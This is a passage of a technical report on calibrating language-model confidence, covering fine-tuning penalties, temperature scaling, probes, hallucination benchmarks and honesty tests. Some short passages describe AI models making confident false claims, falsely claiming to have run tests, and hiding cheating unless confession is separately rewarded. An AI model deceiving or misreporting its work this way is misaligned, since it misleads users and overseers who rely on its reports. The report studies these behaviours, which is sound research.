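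The comparisons show that EUA-Cal gives better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't test it against ordinary fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling. That is the obvious baseline, because temperature scaling doesn't lower accuracy and needs no second round of training.

### How the alternatives work

Label smoothing also trains on a softened target, but softens it equally for every question. With strength $\epsilon$ and $K$ options, the right answer has a target probability of $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/K$ and each of the others has $\epsilon/K$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ with four options, the target for the right answer is 96.25%.

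Distillation takes its softer targets from other trained models, called teachers. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* used two teachers.

Mixup trains a model on blends of two examples. If a blend is 70% a question whose answer is A and 30% one whose answer is B, the target is 70% A and 30% B. Words can't be averaged, so for text, mixup usually blends the numbers the model uses to represent them.

Focal loss keeps the hard target but gives less weight to examples that the model already fits:

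$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the right answer. With $\gamma = 2$, an example with $p = 0.9$ contributes one-hundredth of its usual loss, so raising $p$ further reduces the loss very little. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If one of two options is right 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives that option a probability of only about 69%. On new questions, this bias toward low confidence can offset the overconfidence from fitting the training data.

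Evidential learning replaces logits with an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each option:

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{\sum_j e_j + K}$$

With no evidence, four options get 25% each. Having eight units of evidence for A and none for the others raises A to 75%. Training penalizes evidence for wrong options, and a newer version called IB-EDL also limits how much information can feed into the evidence.

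*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* compares all of these on Llama 3 8B. The last two columns are for models fine-tuned on ARC-Easy and tested on ARC-Challenge:

| Method | ECE | Accuracy | ECE under shift | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.24% | 81.31% | 18.25% | 79.81% |
| Label smoothing | 15.23% | 79.81% | 18.69% | 76.17% |
| Focal loss | 12.97% | 80.94% | 16.26% | 76.99% |
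| Distillation | 11.99% | 81.77% | 16.55% | 77.87% |
| Evidential learning | 11.25% | 80.23% | 13.27% | 79.66% |
| Mixup | 10.53% | 79.61% | 17.85% | 78.50% |
| IB-EDL | 3.98% | 81.03% | 11.14% | 79.80% |
| EUA-Cal | 3.60% | 80.94% | 9.25% | 77.59% |

Label smoothing probably did badly because a strength of 0.05 was too weak. A model that learns to give every answer 96% confidence but gets only 80% right is overconfident by 16 points, close to the 15.23% ECE in the table. On ARC-Easy, where the smoothed model was 92% accurate, the expected gap is about 4 points, and the measured ECE was 3.83%. The paper used one smoothing strength throughout but chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for its own method, EUA-Cal, from a range, which may have favored EUA-Cal.

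IB-EDL is slightly more accurate than EUA-Cal and looks nearly as well calibrated, except when every bin holds the same number of answers. Its calibration error on ARC-Challenge then rises to 9.98%, while EUA-Cal's is 4.17%. With about 59 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 80% confidence would have an error of about 4% by chance, so EUA-Cal's error is about as low as this test can detect. On Qwen3-8B-Base, IB-EDL's ECE was 8.32%, no better than the 8.10% from ordinary fine-tuning, while EUA-Cal's was 2.04%.

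### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Stronger smoothing worked better in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at a strength of 0.1, and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. After training on the Tulu 3 dataset, ECE on MMLU fell from 9.6% to 2.8% for Mistral 7B and from 5.0% to 1.2% for Llama 3 8B. The paper lists identical HellaSwag figures for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B after training on Alpaca, which may be a copying error.

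The benefit of smoothing shrank in the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain that a model with a large vocabulary but small internal layers can't concentrate its probability as sharply, so there is less overconfidence to correct. They prove that the entropy of such a model's predictions has a minimum, which limits how certain it can be, but the proof doesn't show that real models come close to that limit.

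Smoothing can also need much more memory, because the loss depends on the logits for the whole vocabulary. For a batch of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, a standard compiled implementation used 16,000 megabytes. A custom implementation used 1,164 megabytes and took about 11 milliseconds longer.

Label smoothing doesn't work for every model. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that it calibrated an Olmo model well but worsened both calibration and accuracy in a Mistral model. One way to make the penalty more selective is to apply it only to questions the model already knew, as Wang, Shi and colleagues do.

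### Penalties that make errors harder to find

The main comparisons of these penalties on language models use multiple-choice questions and don't report AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* reports that EUA-Cal raised AUROC on images by an average of 1.31 points, but that AUROC measures how well confidence separates familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. EUA-Cal's prototypes also need a fixed set of answer classes, which free text doesn't have.

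The missing measure matters because image classifiers show that a penalty can improve calibration and still damage ranking. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained several networks with methods known to improve calibration. For one 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | AUROC | Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) |
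|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.0099 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.0151 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 |

The composition effect alone is unlikely to explain this. If label smoothing had only removed the errors that were easy to spot, the area under the risk-coverage curve would have shrunk, but it more than doubled. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar harm from popular calibration methods on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023), however, argues that calibration can help detect errors in some tasks with the right technique.

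Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, explain the damage through the largest logit. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing of strength $\epsilon$ adds a downward push on that logit equal to

$$\epsilon\,(1 - P_{\mathrm{error}}) - \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where $P_{\mathrm{error}}$ is the chance that the model's preferred answer is wrong. With four options and a strength of 0.1, the push is 0.075 when the answer is certainly right and −0.025 when it is certainly wrong. Smoothing therefore holds back the model's confidence most where that confidence is deserved.

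They tested this on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same kinds of objects, accepting only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence. The error rate among those answers was 1.8% with ordinary training, 5.2% with smoothing of 0.1 and 10.0% with smoothing of 0.3, even though smoothing improved accuracy over the whole set. On ImageNet, they largely repaired the confidence ranking by scoring each answer with its largest logit divided by a measure of the logits' overall size.

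Their only text experiments used film reviews and a small, older kind of network. Smoothing lowered its overall error rate but raised the error rate among its most confident answers. This is thin evidence about modern language models, but they can also be well calibrated and still rank their correct answers above their wrong ones less reliably. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trained a language model to estimate its confidence from a small number of labeled answers. ECE was low, but AUROC was worse than with a better training method, probably because the model's confidence stayed close to its average accuracy.

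EUA-Cal may avoid this problem, since its targets differ from question to question and preserve some of the anchor's ranking. Checking this would take almost no extra work, because AUROC can be computed from the same answers and confidences as ECE.

### A worked choice among three checkpoints

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests three checkpoints on 1,000 held-out questions with two options each. Checkpoint A comes from the end of epoch 1, B from epoch 3 of the same run, and C from epoch 3 of a run with label smoothing. Each gives only two levels of confidence:

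| Checkpoint | More confident answers | Less confident answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 at 92%, 552 right | 400 at 65%, 260 right | 81.2% | 0% | 0.71 |
| B | 650 at nearly 100%, 611 right | 350 at 93%, 245 right | 85.6% | 12% | 0.72 |
| C | 500 at 88%, 440 right | 500 at 83%, 415 right | 85.5% | 0% | 0.55 |

Temperature scaling can fix B's calibration but not C's confidence ranking, even though C looks best on accuracy and ECE together and B looks worst on ECE before scaling. A temperature of 3 lowers B's two confidence levels to 94% and 70%, which match its accuracy in each group.

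Suppose that a wrong answer costs 10 units if someone relies on it, and having a person review an answer costs 1 unit and catches any mistake. It then pays to accept an answer without review only if its confidence is above 90%:

| Checkpoint | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 48 | 880 |
| B, as trained | 1,000 | 144 | 1,440 |
| B, with a temperature of 3 | 650 | 39 | 740 |
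| C | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The developer should release B with the temperature. If users will see only raw probabilities, A is the better choice despite having the lowest accuracy. C nearly matches B only if people will rely on every answer without review, in which case C makes 145 mistakes and B makes 144.

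## Recalibrating a model after training

A developer can correct a trained model's confidence without changing its weights. The simplest method divides every logit by the same number, which reduces overconfidence but barely changes how answers rank by confidence. If that ranking is also poor, another signal, such as a probe on the model's activations, may work better. A probe can also show whether the model still contains information about its errors, but only for questions like those used to fit the probe.

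### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling starts with held-out questions whose right answers the developer knows. For each candidate temperature $T$, divide the model's logits by $T$ and apply softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Then keep the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss. Suppose that every question has two options, that the model's preferred option always leads by a logit gap of 4, and that it is right 88% of the time:

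| Temperature | Logit gap after scaling | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 0.498 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.367 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 0.433 |

A temperature of 2 wins, and it brings confidence down from 98% to the true 88%.

Dividing a model's logits by a single temperature doesn't change its accuracy. With two answer options, it also preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, because it scales every logit gap by the same factor. A single temperature can therefore repair calibration, but if confidence has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, it can't restore that separation.

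With more than two options, changing the temperature can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose two questions have four options each. On question A, the other three logits are 1.5, 10 and 10 below the top one. On question B, all three are 3 below. At a temperature of 1, confidence is 82% on A and 87% on B. At 2, it is 67% on A and 60% on B, because B's three lower options together gain more probability than A's one close option. Answers of several tokens can also change rank, because each token has its own set of alternatives. A developer shouldn't count on these shifts to improve the ranking.

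The right temperature also depends on the questions. If only 73% of the answers in the table were right, the best temperature would be 4. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied temperatures from one set of factual questions to others and found that ECE was 0.089 higher on average than on the original set. The labeled questions should therefore come from the domain where people will use the model.

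### The base model as a reference

Labels are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, do without them by using the base model, which is often better calibrated. They give both models the same unlabeled questions and choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's probabilities $p$:

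$$\min_T \sum_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z(x)/T)\bigr)$$

If the base model gives "C" a probability of 88% and the tuned model prefers "C" by a gap of 4 logits, a temperature of 2 brings the tuned model's probability to about 88% as well.

This fails when the models prefer different answers. Suppose the base model gives "C" only 12%. No temperature can lower the tuned model's confidence in its preferred answer below 50%, so the closest match is at an infinite temperature. With one such question for every three on which the models agree, the best temperature rises from 2 to 5, and the tuned model's confidence falls to 69% on both kinds of question. The base model's confidence is also a poor guide to the tuned model's accuracy where they disagree, because tuning may have corrected the base model's mistakes. If the models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the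 tuned model is right 50% of the time and the base model 30%, copying the base model's confidence leaves the tuned model underconfident by 6 points overall.

The method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer. Average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU was:

| Model | Untreated | DACA | Temperature fitted with labels |
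|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

DACA did better than a temperature fitted to labeled data for three of the four models, probably because each subject had few labeled questions for fitting. Some of the remaining error may be sampling noise, since many subjects also have small test sets.

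The reference can come from another model family. DACA cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0% with the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference.

DACA, which adjusts a single temperature, also removed most of the calibration error after each stage of tuning. On the same medical questions, a Llama 3.1 8B model had an ECE of 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after RLVR. In this series, DPO added about ten points of error and RLVR added almost none. DACA reduced the ECE at the three stages to 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0%.

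Luo, Wang and colleagues also report that answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate after DACA. This doesn't show that confidence became better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, because DACA lowers confidence and so fewer answers exceed the same threshold.

### Using some of the disagreements

DACA discards a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SupportCal* that tuned models typically disagreed with their base models on 29% of the medical questions and 47% of a set of mathematics problems. Calibration improved when they put back about half of these disagreements, but got worse again as the share they put back approached 100%.

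Their analysis helps explain why some disagreements are useful. For a single question with $K$ options, a finite best temperature exists exactly when

$$\sum_k p_k z_k > \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

Every disagreement fails this test when there are two options, but a disagreement can pass when there are more. This contradicts the DACA paper's general rule that the temperature goes to infinity when the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. Suppose the tuned model's logits are 4, 3.9, 0 and 0, and the base model gives the options 5%, 93%, 1% and 1%. The left side is 3.83 and the right side is 1.98, so the best temperature is finite. The tuned model nearly chose the base model's answer, so the comparison is still informative.

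SupportCal weights each disagreement by the ratio of the probability the base model gives the tuned model's answer to the probability it gives its own top answer, and by the same ratio in other base models. On the medical questions, average ECE over 12 models was 31.9% without recalibration, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. Many disagreements push the temperature up, which lowers confidence, so SupportCal's improvement over DACA suggests that DACA leaves models slightly overconfident.

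### Free text and reasoning models

For free-text answers, Tan and colleagues have the base model score the tuned model's answer, and use the average token probability as the confidence. A cheaper version trains a linear map from the tuned model's final activations to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer. ECE for Llama 3.1 8B was:

| Question set | Untreated | Scored by the base model | Linear map | Temperature fitted with labels |
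|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |

Using the base model's confidence to recalibrate the tuned model works nearly as well as using labels on TriviaQA, but leaves large errors on the other three datasets. Tan and colleagues conclude from the linear map that tuning doesn't entirely destroy calibration information. Their conclusion concerns the level of confidence more than how confidence ranks the answers. On TriviaQA, the base model's confidence and the temperature fitted with labels had Brier scores within 0.007 of each other for all three models tested, so there is little sign that the base model ranked the answers better.

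Base models are a poor reference for recalibrating models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on mathematics and factual questions. The base model's probability for the final answer had an average AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51, and its probability for the whole response had an average of 0.34 to 0.43, which is worse than chance. Agreement among 100 samples scored 0.81 to 0.85. The base model probably does poorly because the long reasoning is unlike the text it learned from.

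Their own method trains a confidence head, a small add-on that predicts confidence from the model's activations. The model answers each unlabeled question at least twice, and the head learns to predict whether another answer will agree with the first. Isotonic regression then uses new pairs of answers to fit a step function, which never decreases, from the head's score to the observed rate of agreement. Each pair shows only whether two answers agree, but averaging over many questions gives the right rate. After this training, the model needs to answer each question only once. Across nine reasoning models, the method brought confidence substantially closer to accuracy. However, like any score based on agreement, the head misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

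### Testing whether the information remains

Researchers can test whether tuning has removed information about errors or only hidden it by fitting one probe to the base model and another to the tuned model, each on that model's own graded answers. They can then compare the AUROC of the probes with that of the models' output scores. If only the output's AUROC has fallen, a probe can still recover the signal. If both have fallen, including on questions whose grade didn't change, tuning has probably damaged the information, or at least made it harder for a simple probe to detect.

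No published study seems to make this full comparison between a base model and its finished chat version. Hu and colleagues made it for one epoch of fine-tuning, after which most output scores had improved and probes gave mixed results. Cohen and colleagues tested only probes. Average probe accuracy rose from 69% to 73% after tuning for Llama 3.1 8B and stayed at 72% for Qwen3-14B, which is some evidence that tuning preserves the information the probes use.

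However, the output signal can almost disappear. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common in the chat versions. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures agreement in meaning among samples, was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for chat models, where 0.5 is chance. Chat models repeated the same wrong answer across samples in 68% of the confident errors. The paper describes repeated sampling only for confident errors, so the 0.51 may not apply to all answers.

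They also converted each layer's activations into token probabilities, and found that confident right and wrong answers developed similarly until the last layers. But this method reads activations through the model's own output layer, so a trained probe might still find a difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect when a model was working from a corrupted intermediate result, while the model's stated confidence reflected only whether the output looked plausible.

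A high probe AUROC may also come from recognizing hard questions. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests, but a control using only prompt length reached 0.657. A stricter control compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and features of the question. Across different questions, activations added only about 0.05 to AUROC.

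### Probes on new kinds of questions

Probes often fail outside the domain they were trained on. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted to TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, but a probe fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99. The model did hold the information, in a direction almost perpendicular to the one fitted to TruthfulQA. A probe's failure on a new dataset therefore doesn't show that the model lacks an error signal.

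Probes transfer better between related domains. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for factual recall worked on one another's question sets but generally failed on new tasks. Transfer also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when it was moved to another dataset, while Gemma and Qwen probes kept none. In *The Confidence Manifold*, fitting one probe to several datasets together raised AUROC on unseen datasets by 23 to 42 points for the three models with detailed results.

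It is unclear whether tuning makes probes harder to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred better between factual truth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in base models than in chat models. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes generally transferred better in chat models. Both tested probes for true and false statements, which is a different task from detecting a model's own errors.

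### Which repair to try first

Developers need a few hundred graded questions from the intended domain to check whether a recalibration method worked, even if the method uses no labels. They should also decide in advance what error rate is acceptable and how many questions the model must still answer.

1. **Fit a temperature.** Use labels if possible, DACA for multiple-choice questions without labels, or agreement between samples for reasoning models. If ECE is still high but AUROC is good, try isotonic regression. Retraining is needed at this step only if AUROC is too low and users can see no other score.
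2. **Try other output scores.** Measure agreement among samples, and ask the model to judge its answer after moving it into the user's message. If one of these ranks answers well, recalibrate it and use it. If none does and nobody can read the activations, retrain.
3. **Fit a probe to graded answers from the intended domain.** Compare it with a baseline that sees only the question. If it does clearly better and meets the target, use it as a confidence head. If it does no better than the baseline, or if users need the model itself to express doubt, retrain.

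Agreement among a model's sampled answers can sometimes replace special training. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned model with eight samples per question had an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.51 (lower is better), the same as a model trained with a calibration reward. A model trained with the paper's own reward reached 0.44 with a single answer.

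If retraining is necessary, a good probe result is encouraging, because *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state its confidence mostly sharpened a structure that was already there. The supervised round that Xie and colleagues ran after reinforcement learning improved both calibration and ranking, but accuracy depended on the training text. It fell from 92.5% to 83.1% with the standard written solutions to school mathematics problems, and rose to 94.6% with correct solutions that the model had written itself.

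## Judging the honesty of frontier models

People choosing a commercial model can ask it questions, ask how sure it is and count how often it declines to answer. Most can't save its checkpoints or fit a probe to its activations, and many can't read its token probabilities. Tests that rely only on a model's responses show large differences in how readily the leading models guess, but they reveal much less about how well each model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They also can't show whether longer training is responsible for the differences.

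### Knowing, stating and declining

Suppose someone asks a model when a little-known chemist was born. Its sampled answers range over several decades, and a probe estimates a 20% chance that the most common one is right. The model still answers "1874" without expressing doubt, even though it has useful information about its error.

An outsider therefore has to judge whether the model can recognize its errors, whether it states its doubts and whether it abstains. Training can improve one of these without the others. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, for example, models trained on right-or-wrong rewards still contained information that distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, but their stated confidence was far above their accuracy.

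If honesty means reporting what one's information supports, a calibrated model can still be dishonest. Suppose a model internally estimates that it has a 95% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 45% chance on the other half, and both estimates are accurate. If it reports 70% every time, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it misreports its estimate on every question. Calibration also doesn't measure whether a model truthfully describes its work. A coding model can give an accurate probability that its program works while falsely claiming to have run the tests.

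The reverse can also happen, because a model whose internal confidence estimates are too high will be overconfident even if it reports them faithfully. An outside observer can't distinguish this from a model that claims more confidence than it has.

Refusals are ambiguous as well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Most refusals came on questions such as what the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel is, and most of those refusals were about copyright. Some models almost never refused and gave a low confidence instead.

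### How often the leading models guess

The most widely quoted figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) described 6,000 questions on 42 topics. What the firm calls the hallucination rate, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

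The denominator leaves out right answers, so a rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with it. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

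The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong. With $a$ for accuracy, the net score is $a - h(1-a)$, which makes it possible to work out some figures that the articles leave out:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 54 |
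| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 48 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than either Gemini model, but about one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with one in 14 for Carbon and one in 24 for Argon.

This doesn't show that the Gemini models are better at recognizing their errors. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 600 questions and on 15% of another 400, and is more confident on the first group. Its AUROC is 0.875. If it answers everything, it gets 600 right and 400 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If it declines the 400 harder questions, it gets 540 right and 60 wrong, and the rate drops to 60 out of 460, or 13%. The rate drops only because the model's cut-off for answering has changed, since its knowledge and confidence are the same in both cases.

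A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the first version of the test, at 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%. To measure separability, a tester would have to make each model answer the questions it had declined, and check whether those answers are wrong more often than the ones it gave when it could decline. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o had the two rounds this requires, one with the option to decline and one without.

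The spread in hallucination rates among strong models is evidence against a simple effect of scale. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are one point apart on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, but their hallucination rates are 11% and 50%. Rates have also both risen and fallen between successive releases from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. On the newer version of the test, it then rose from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate rose from 4% in Argon to 11% in Carbon, while its accuracy rose ten points. Post-training choices seem a more likely cause than size, though outsiders can't check this.

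Comparisons over time need figures from the same version of the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15%. A month later, on version 1.1, it was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's rate had barely changed. The firm says version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. That explanation is puzzling for Argon. Its wrong answers fell from about 7.5 to 2 per 100 questions, but it should have made few errors on the easy questions that were dropped.

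### Why grading can reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation for why models guess. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize it, most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a blind guess always beats declining to answer. Developers who train and select models for such benchmarks therefore reward confident guessing.

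The arithmetic is short. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-k$ for a wrong answer. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With no penalty, any chance at all makes a guess worthwhile. A pure guess among four options is worth a quarter of a point. With a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, the same guess costs half a point on average, and answering pays only above 50%. A penalty of 3 moves the break-even point to 75%, and a penalty of 9 moves it to 90%.

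The choice of penalty also decides which model comes out ahead. Using the figures above, and assuming that each model would give the same answers whatever the penalty, the scores per 100 questions are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 48 | 58 | 65 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 42 | 44 | 13 |
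| 9 | 90% | 29 | 16 | −91 |

Each model scores best under at least one rule. The assumption is probably unfair to Claude Opus 5.5, because a model told about a penalty of 9 might decline to answer far more often.

The incentive argument explains why a model is willing to answer, but not why it would lose information about its errors. A model can correctly estimate that an answer has a 10% chance of being right and still do best by giving it. Public benchmarks also can't be the whole explanation, because every company faces the same ones and the hallucination rates still range from 4% to 59%.

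Changing the grading creates other problems. One penalty doesn't suit every task. Artificial Analysis accepts that attempts that might fail are useful in coding, and objects mainly to made-up facts. Models could also learn the particular way a test lets them decline. In its Decision Index, a separate benchmark for models that choose among options, Artificial Analysis (2026) now words the "I don't know" option in ten different ways. The index's main score gives right answers more than 50 points out of 100 and wrong answers less than 50, and the model's confidence adjusts the score within each half.

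Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would keep the existing scores unchanged and add a calibration score. They consider the two reforms compatible. However, a calibration score alone would not reveal a loss of separability.

### Rewarding a separate confession

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5 Thinking to report, after answering, whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. During training, they rewarded the report only for its honesty, and the report did not affect the reward for the answer.

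Rewarding the answer and the report separately matters because a single reward would encourage the model to hide its faults. Under a single reward, an answer that cheats on a test might earn 1 point if nobody notices and 0 if the model admits it, so the model does better by staying silent. With separate rewards, the answer keeps its point either way and an honest report earns another, so admitting the fault raises the total. The method still depends on the report's grader, because a model that can fool this grader gains nothing by confessing.

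The researchers found that when the model lied or left out a fault in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and that training made confessions modestly more honest. Confessions can help when a model has information it doesn't express, but not when it sincerely believes a false statement. The rewards for calibrated confidence that Damani and colleagues tested aim instead to make the confidence number attached to an answer accurate.

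A confession can serve as a confidence score with two values. If a model confessed to a problem in 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, the AUROC would be 0.85. Reporting both percentages would let outsiders compare confessions with stated confidence on the same questions.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Stated confidence is the only numerical signal that anyone can get from any chat model. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested it in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

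Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a set in which little besides difficulty varies. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

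Between these two extremes, confidence rose about 0.56 points for each point of true probability. If the relationship is linear, the models are overconfident when the true probability is below about 66% and underconfident above that. Michael and colleagues point out that people show the same pattern, and that it arises whenever confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy.

This complicates comparisons between older and newer models. Suppose confidence follows this line before and after extra training, and accuracy on a fixed test rises from 50% to 80%. The model goes from 7 points of overconfidence to 6 points of underconfidence, although it responds to difficulty as before. If the testers switch to a harder test, as they often do when scores get high, the overconfidence returns.

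Models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the others. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, compared with 0.150. The closest comparison to a test of extra training is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which were trained from the same base model. R1 had much more reinforcement learning for reasoning, and its ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3. But R1 also reasons at greater length before answering, so the comparison can't separate the effects of its training and its longer reasoning.

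Two choices in the study limit what it shows about honesty. The researchers dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", which removed some real expressions of doubt. They also kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable format, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. The preregistration gives less assurance for LifeEval, because the researchers changed its scoring rule afterward.

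In ConfidenceBench, which covers slightly newer models, ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. They report Brier scores, where lower is better and random answers at 25% confidence would earn 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than random. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models didn't always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, at 0.367, behind Gemini 2.5 models.

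The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates, so comparing confidence alone requires adjusting for accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by giving every answer 82.7% confidence. Its actual score was 28% better than that. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, which is 50% better than the 0.208 that a constant 70.5% confidence would have earned. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's, even though Gemini had the slightly better Brier score.

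### What the companies report

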